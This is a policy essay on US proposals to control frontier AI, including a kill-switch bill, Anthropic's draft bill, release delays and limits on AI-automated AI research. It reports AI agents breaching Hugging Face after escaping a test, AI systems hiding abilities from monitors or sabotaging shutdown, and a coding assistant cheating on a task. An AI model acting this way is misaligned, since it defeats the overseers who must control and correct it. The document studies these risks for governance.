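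This episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about unilateral power better than any of their historical examples. Officials acted on anticipated harm, cut off access for many people who had done nothing wrong, and gave no public reason. But the episode also shows that the government can already take a model off the market without a new law. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have only secret, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

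### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress that would create one such process. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to be able to cut off users or shut down a system. The rules would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer those systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

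The secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
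- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs

The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just met the $500 million threshold.

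The bill is less precautionary than it sounds, because an order can come only after an incident. It also deals with what a system does on its own, so the company receiving the order would usually bear much of the responsibility. But three of the four kinds of incident don't require any injury or damage, and the very loose definition of loss of control includes any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that cheats on a customer's task might qualify, and the only limit on the order would then be that it must be "proportionate". Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, worries that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who may use them, on what, and when. Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who may issue an order but much less clear about when they may do so.

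The bill might not have covered the breach at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill makes an exception for red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a "controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply because the agents had left that environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

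The kill switch wouldn't do much about open-weight models either, since it couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. A developer that only published weights, without running the model as a service, might not fall under the bill. That should reassure people who fear a hidden ban on open models. However, the secretary could revise the definitions each year and would have to consider how companies release their weights.

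In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, so he will be in a good position to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by then.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposal would require a judge to rule before the government could block a model. The company had been circulating the draft in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. A spokesperson described it as a version of the policy framework Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

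The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The June framework had seemed tougher because its standard, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with no mention of imminence.

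The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without going to court first.

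The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. As written, it would probably have prevented the emergency shutdown orders that California proposed a month later. Calvin thinks it might leave courts with less power to restrict a model than they have today. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state law.

Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government, which is understandable after June. He also thinks its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

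The table applies Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria to all four measures. They have judged only voluntary testing themselves, so the other three verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

| Measure | Acts before harm? | Burdens people who aren't responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | Yes, but only asks for a delay | Slightly | Yes, though it restricts nobody by law |
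| Order against Fable and Mythos | Yes | Yes | Mostly, through an unpublished letter under an old statute |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only the duty to prepare, since an order needs an incident | Usually not | No, but court review comes after the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, if the harm is imminent | Yes, in cases of misuse | No, and a judge decides first |

By these standards, both bills are far less extraordinary than what the government did in June. Anthropic's draft does well on lawful process because officials would find it hard to use, which is also why safety advocates dislike it. The marks measure only how much a power threatens freedom, not whether it would work in time.

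### What a few months could buy

In May, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that the best models were "at most a few months" ahead of what anyone can obtain. Later estimates support this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

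The gap limits how long it is useful to hold a model back. Suppose the government lets only chosen defenders use a new model. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one, criminals can use that, so withholding the first model achieves little. If the gap is L months and a defense takes T months to put in place, people remain exposed for T − L months, or not at all if T is smaller than L. The 90-day review in the draft executive order would have taken up the entire overall gap, but only about half of the gap in cybersecurity.

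The table compares the gap with how long some defenses have recently taken.

| Defense | Recent pace | Done in 3 months? | Done in 6 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies repair their own code | Customers of one Anthropic service fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks | Largely | Largely |
| A researcher reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it | Researchers usually allow 90 days | Barely | Yes |
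| Volunteers repair open-source software | Under 1% of the apparent flaws from Anthropic's scans had a recorded fix after about seven months | No | No |
| The White House revises its DNA screening rules | No clear result more than a year after a 90-day deadline was set | No | No |
| Congress passes a new safety law | The Kill Switch Act was still in committee after four months | No | Unlikely |

A delay of this length would therefore help Mozilla or a large bank much more than a rural hospital that depends on other people's fixes. It would also help more against hacking than against biological attacks, where the unfinished work is mostly in government.

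Even slow defenders would gain from a delay. If a utility needs a year to secure its systems, a lead of six and a half months cuts its exposure from 12 months to five and a half, and a three-month lead cuts it to nine. Defenders could also get the same head start on each new model. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "few months" understates this gain. Their better point is that work on DNA screening and safer logins can begin before a dangerous model exists. A government that starts this work now needs a shorter delay later.

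The estimates could mislead in either direction. Raschka compared open models with publicly available closed ones, but companies also have stronger models they haven't released. Defenders who got access as soon as a model was finished might therefore have a longer lead. Some developers also train their models on the outputs of rivals' models, so withholding those models would slow them down. On the other hand, the leading open models are Chinese, as Leicht notes. The US government can delay an American release, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

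### Why safety advocates would still want the power

A safety advocate can accept all these figures and still want the government to be able to stop a release. If one attack could kill thousands of people, an extra three months of protection would be very valuable, even if it left some hospitals exposed afterward.

A delay of a few months matters even more to people who expect AI to speed up its own development. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-4 makes about 13 years of ordinary research progress in three months, and the company OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival by only two months. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anything like this to happen. A delay would also help only if people used it to make the system safe and the rival slowed down too.

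Safety advocates also argue for waiting when officials are unsure how dangerous a model is, because a government can correct an unnecessary delay but not a mistaken release. Anthropic could switch Fable off the day it received the order, and switch it on again when Commerce relented. No one could have switched off a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's history suggests that restrictions can also be hard to undo, since the government took years to give up its controls on encryption. Leicht expects officials to overreach and then, under criticism, withdraw only some of the restrictions. Still, a court or legislature can undo a bad rule, while nobody can recall published weights, so the argument from irreversibility is strong for open releases and fairly weak for models that a company runs itself.

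A government could act on this difference by letting a company sell access to a new model immediately but making it wait some months to publish the weights, so that defenders could use the model first. But defenders who need to run a model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did, would have only older models during the wait. The rule would also bind only companies that the government can regulate.

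Some safety advocates have proposed definite limits on restrictions. The Kill Switch Act has cost and revenue thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act limits each suspension to 90 days. Others, such as Scher and colleagues in their draft treaty, would go as far as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. In between, Anthropic has called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" in a June proposal quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

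Slowing development would take more than control over releases. The executive order applies when a company is about to share a model, and the Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to others. Neither would stop a company from keeping its best model to itself and using it to build the next one.

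## Rules for AI that automates AI research

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its systems, and that its engineers shipped around eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before, according to Scientific American. Companies, safety advocates and members of Congress spent much of the following months arguing over whether to slow AI development, an idea they call "pacing". According to Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, the biggest question in that debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

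Narayanan doubts that automated AI research will lead to superintelligence, but he thinks that AI research done without human involvement would be a better target for regulation than the size of a model or the harm it might do.

### Six steps that people run together

Narayanan explained his view in a September 2026 note about a chart from Anthropic. The chart showed how far the company had automated its work, with the highest level of automation still at 0%. He appreciated the openness but thought people were reading an intelligence explosion into the chart. He listed six things and put a "not equal" sign between each and the next. He didn't define them, so the examples in the table are only illustrations, and some of the reasons go beyond his note.

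| Step | Example at an AI company | Why the next step might not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating tasks | A researcher asks an agent to fix a training program and checks the result | The agent may fail too often to work unchecked |
| Automating tasks | The agent fixes such programs reliably by itself | Somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth doing |
| Automating the process | Agents choose, run and interpret the experiments | They may produce many results but few new ideas |
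| Faster progress | Better models arrive sooner | The gain may happen once and then stop |
| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Each model builds a better successor, which does the same | Each improvement may be harder to find than the last |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities shoot up | |

Narayanan's main precedent is programming. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that software output would explode and programmers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off.

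Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science, in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. A laboratory can count its experiments immediately but learns only much later which ones mattered. Narayanan thinks it is too early to say whether this will hurt the companies that rely on AI for research.

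Even if AI could do every task that anyone can specify, he expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. For example, a researcher might notice that a successful experiment has answered the wrong question.

One weakness of the comparison with programming is that better accounting software doesn't improve the programmers who wrote it, while a better model can do more of the research for the next one. AI might also learn to do the work between tasks. Narayanan denies only that each step guarantees the next, so all six steps could still happen.

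### How far the companies have got

The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes shows how much work AI has taken over, but not whether AI could finish a project alone. Suppose a hypothetical project has ten tasks and an agent gets one attempt at each. If it has a 50% chance of completing each task, it would finish the project about 0.1% of the time, and an 80% chance would raise that to about 11%. Agents can retry failed tasks, but only if they notice the failure.

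Narayanan's research group has studied how well AI agents do open-ended research. He says the work found limitations in areas such as creativity and judgment, but he doesn't base his argument on them because he thinks AI could overcome them soon.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a claim that is harder to square with Narayanan's view because it concerns the pace of progress itself. He wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Amodei runs one of the companies he was describing, so his account isn't independent, though he was using it to argue for a slowdown. The eightfold rise in code doesn't confirm Amodei's claim, since Narayanan's point is that people can produce much more without making much more progress.

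Amodei calls this speed-up the start of RSI, but he applies the term to any use of AI to improve the next models. RSI in the stricter sense, in which models build their own successors, hasn't happened. Anthropic said in June that "we are not there yet", as Scientific American reported.

### Why faster research might not explode

Some skeptics think the danger is overstated even if AI takes over AI research. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to create. He pointed out that companies like Intel already combine thousands of skilled people with powerful computers to design better computers, and that this has led to steady progress without an intelligence explosion.

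A simple model shows how strongly that difficulty affects the growth of AI capability. Suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to its capability C. If reaching capability C takes Cᵏ units of research in total, capability grows at a rate proportional to C²⁻ᵏ/k.

- **If k is less than 1,** growth gets faster and faster and, on paper, becomes infinite in a finite time.
- **If k is 1,** growth is exponential.
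- **If k is 2,** capability rises at a constant rate.
- **If k is 3,** growth slows down as AI improves.

Naam's argument implies that k is greater than 1, but nobody knows its value. The model also leaves out chips, data and the time experiments take. Narayanan thinks outside obstacles like these would keep even genuine recursive self-improvement from producing superintelligence.

In interviews reported by the newsletter The Attack Surface, people said that discussions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) regularly reach the chief executives of AI companies but meet more skepticism in academia. One explanation they gave is that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. This is a reason to discount the companies' confidence somewhat, though their employees have also seen models that academics haven't.

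Automated research may be unsafe even if capability rises at a constant rate, because the AI could still reach a point where people no longer understand what it is doing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused trouble without an intelligence explosion.

### Whether Narayanan can support a limit

Narayanan considers the human bottleneck in AI research a good thing because it keeps people in control. They can stay in control without being involved in every task, as long as they can check the work at enough points and companies invest enough in understanding and controlling AI. What he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) could upset that balance. He therefore suggests that this closed loop is a more important and "tractable" target for lawmakers than superintelligence or models that pass some limit on computing power or harm.

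OpenAI and Anthropic say similar things. In a post that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also thinks AI can't yet do it but may be able to soon, and he calls it dangerous for any company to try.

In May, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than other rules. A ban on closed loops would be such a restriction, but it would have only one of their three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It would burden the company creating the danger rather than a third party, and Congress could pass it in the normal way. It also wouldn't be nonproliferation, because it would restrict a practice rather than who may have powerful AI.

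The ban is close to a no-regret policy. If people remain essential to research, as Narayanan predicts, requiring companies to involve them would burden those companies very little. If he is wrong, the ban would apply in the situation where he and Kapoor have admitted their thesis is most likely to fail.

His two positions are therefore compatible, but they don't commit him to a ban. A "target for regulation" could mean a ban or compulsory reporting. In May, he and Kapoor considered a restriction more extraordinary when a milder measure could deal with the same danger, and compulsory reporting might do so here. Their doubts about enforcement could also apply. Large experiments need data centers today, but if small groups could one day run a closed loop with an open-weight model, a rule for a few big companies wouldn't stop them.

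Calling the problem "tractable" is more questionable. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has an $875,000 grant to work on it, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Its researcher Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, which can already involve using AI to improve AI, for example by cleaning training data.

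### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants the limit to be a delay. In September, he gave the speed of progress and the Hugging Face breach as his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a slowdown, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on alignment. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access, that democratic governments and companies coordinate on limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

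On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company with a frontier model that had "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

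Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve later models' capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the delay could grow over time. Michael Parekh writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

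Safety advocates have tried to work out what these delays would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave median estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
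| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. He expects the six-week postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. All these figures are very uncertain and come from a model of the fast takeoff that Narayanan doesn't expect.

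Lifland and his colleagues welcomed the waiting period but want to go much further, by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argued that the driver should stop the car. To judge the 14-day wait, he supposed that AI would need six more generations after self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

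The waiting period also has a different aim from Narayanan's. It limits how soon a company can use a new model, but after the wait the company could let that model do research unsupervised, and a company that had people check every step would have to wait just as long. If Narayanan is right that people keep the process under control, a rule should distinguish between the two. Amodei's other proposals, such as outside evaluators and compulsory testing, would partly make up for this.

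A company could also get around the wait by exploiting how the rules define their terms. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when training ends, so a company could use an unfinished version while training continues. A law that applied only to "significantly greater" capabilities would encourage companies to improve their models in many small steps. Some research is also hard to classify, such as a method for making a model follow instructions, which is alignment work but also makes the model more useful for building the next one.

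### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework treats AI-accelerated AI development as a separate category of catastrophic risk, according to Quartz (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has no such category and covers much the same dangers as California's SB 53, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The bill would cover automated research only if it created a foreseeable risk of one of these dangers on a catastrophic scale.

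The bill could still affect automated research. Its emergency powers would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development or internal use, as well as its public release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. At the largest companies, a licensed verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

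But the verifier would have to judge risks by a loose standard. Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a verifier who agreed with him could accept a great deal of risk to get those cures.

The definitions leave other gaps. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model only when they made it available to others, so a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor without publishing a report. The bill also covers only general-purpose models, so a company might argue that it doesn't apply to a system trained only to design AI.

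The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is poorly suited to recursive self-improvement (RSI) because officials could raise it but not lower it. If AI discovered a way to train models with much less compute, a company could build a stronger model below the threshold, and the law would not cover it. This is a good argument for Narayanan's view that compute is the wrong target.

### Measuring the human share

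A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would deal directly with recursive self-improvement (RSI). Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it the month after the Hugging Face breach. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presents it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

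The bill would have the federal AI testing center track how well AI does AI research and test models for this ability before release. Evaluators could also ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work they complete without human review. A rule against closed loops would need these estimates. The bill wouldn't stop any research, so skeptics could support it as a way to gather evidence.

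Its weakness is that the requests would be part of testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without an agreement would apparently have no requests to answer. The testing center is also short of money and permanent leadership.

Embedded auditors could check such figures from inside the companies. In a September 2026 paper, scientists at AI laboratories asked for reporting and embedded auditors. That same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic has since begun working with some such evaluators. As with other auditors, their independence would be in doubt if the company could choose or dismiss them.

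Auditors who are always present are harder to evade than a threshold because they don't need a trigger. They could see whether a company had started using an unfinished model, or whether its "safety research" was mostly making models more capable. But a company could still decide which teams count as doing AI research and hide the rest from the auditors.

The table compares the proposals. Narayanan has named only a target, so the last row describes a rule that would follow from his note.

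| Proposal | What triggers it | Who checks | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic, and potentially its embedded evaluators | Use the model before training ends |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | A government agency | Make many small improvements |
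| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, plus high revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Train a specialized model, or a strong one with less computing |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A testing agreement with the government | The federal testing center | Decline to sign an agreement |
| Reporting and embedded auditors | Nothing, if the auditors are always present | The auditors | Classify work as something other than AI research |
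| A rule against closed loops | Research with no meaningful human involvement | Not specified | Have an employee approve everything |

The evasion in the last row would be the easiest. An employee who approves 500 experiments a day is technically in the loop but can't understand most of them. Lawmakers could require companies to show that people sometimes reject the AI's proposals, or that the staff who approve an experiment can explain it to an auditor. These tests would be imperfect, and they would slow research if the AI's work became too hard for its supervisors to understand. Narayanan, OpenAI and Amodei all say that this is when people should be most careful about letting the research continue.

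In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found the same difficulty in a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June. OpenAI specified how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how to measure the risks or set the thresholds. The institute expects most of that work to fall to policymakers, who would need the companies' internal figures to do it.
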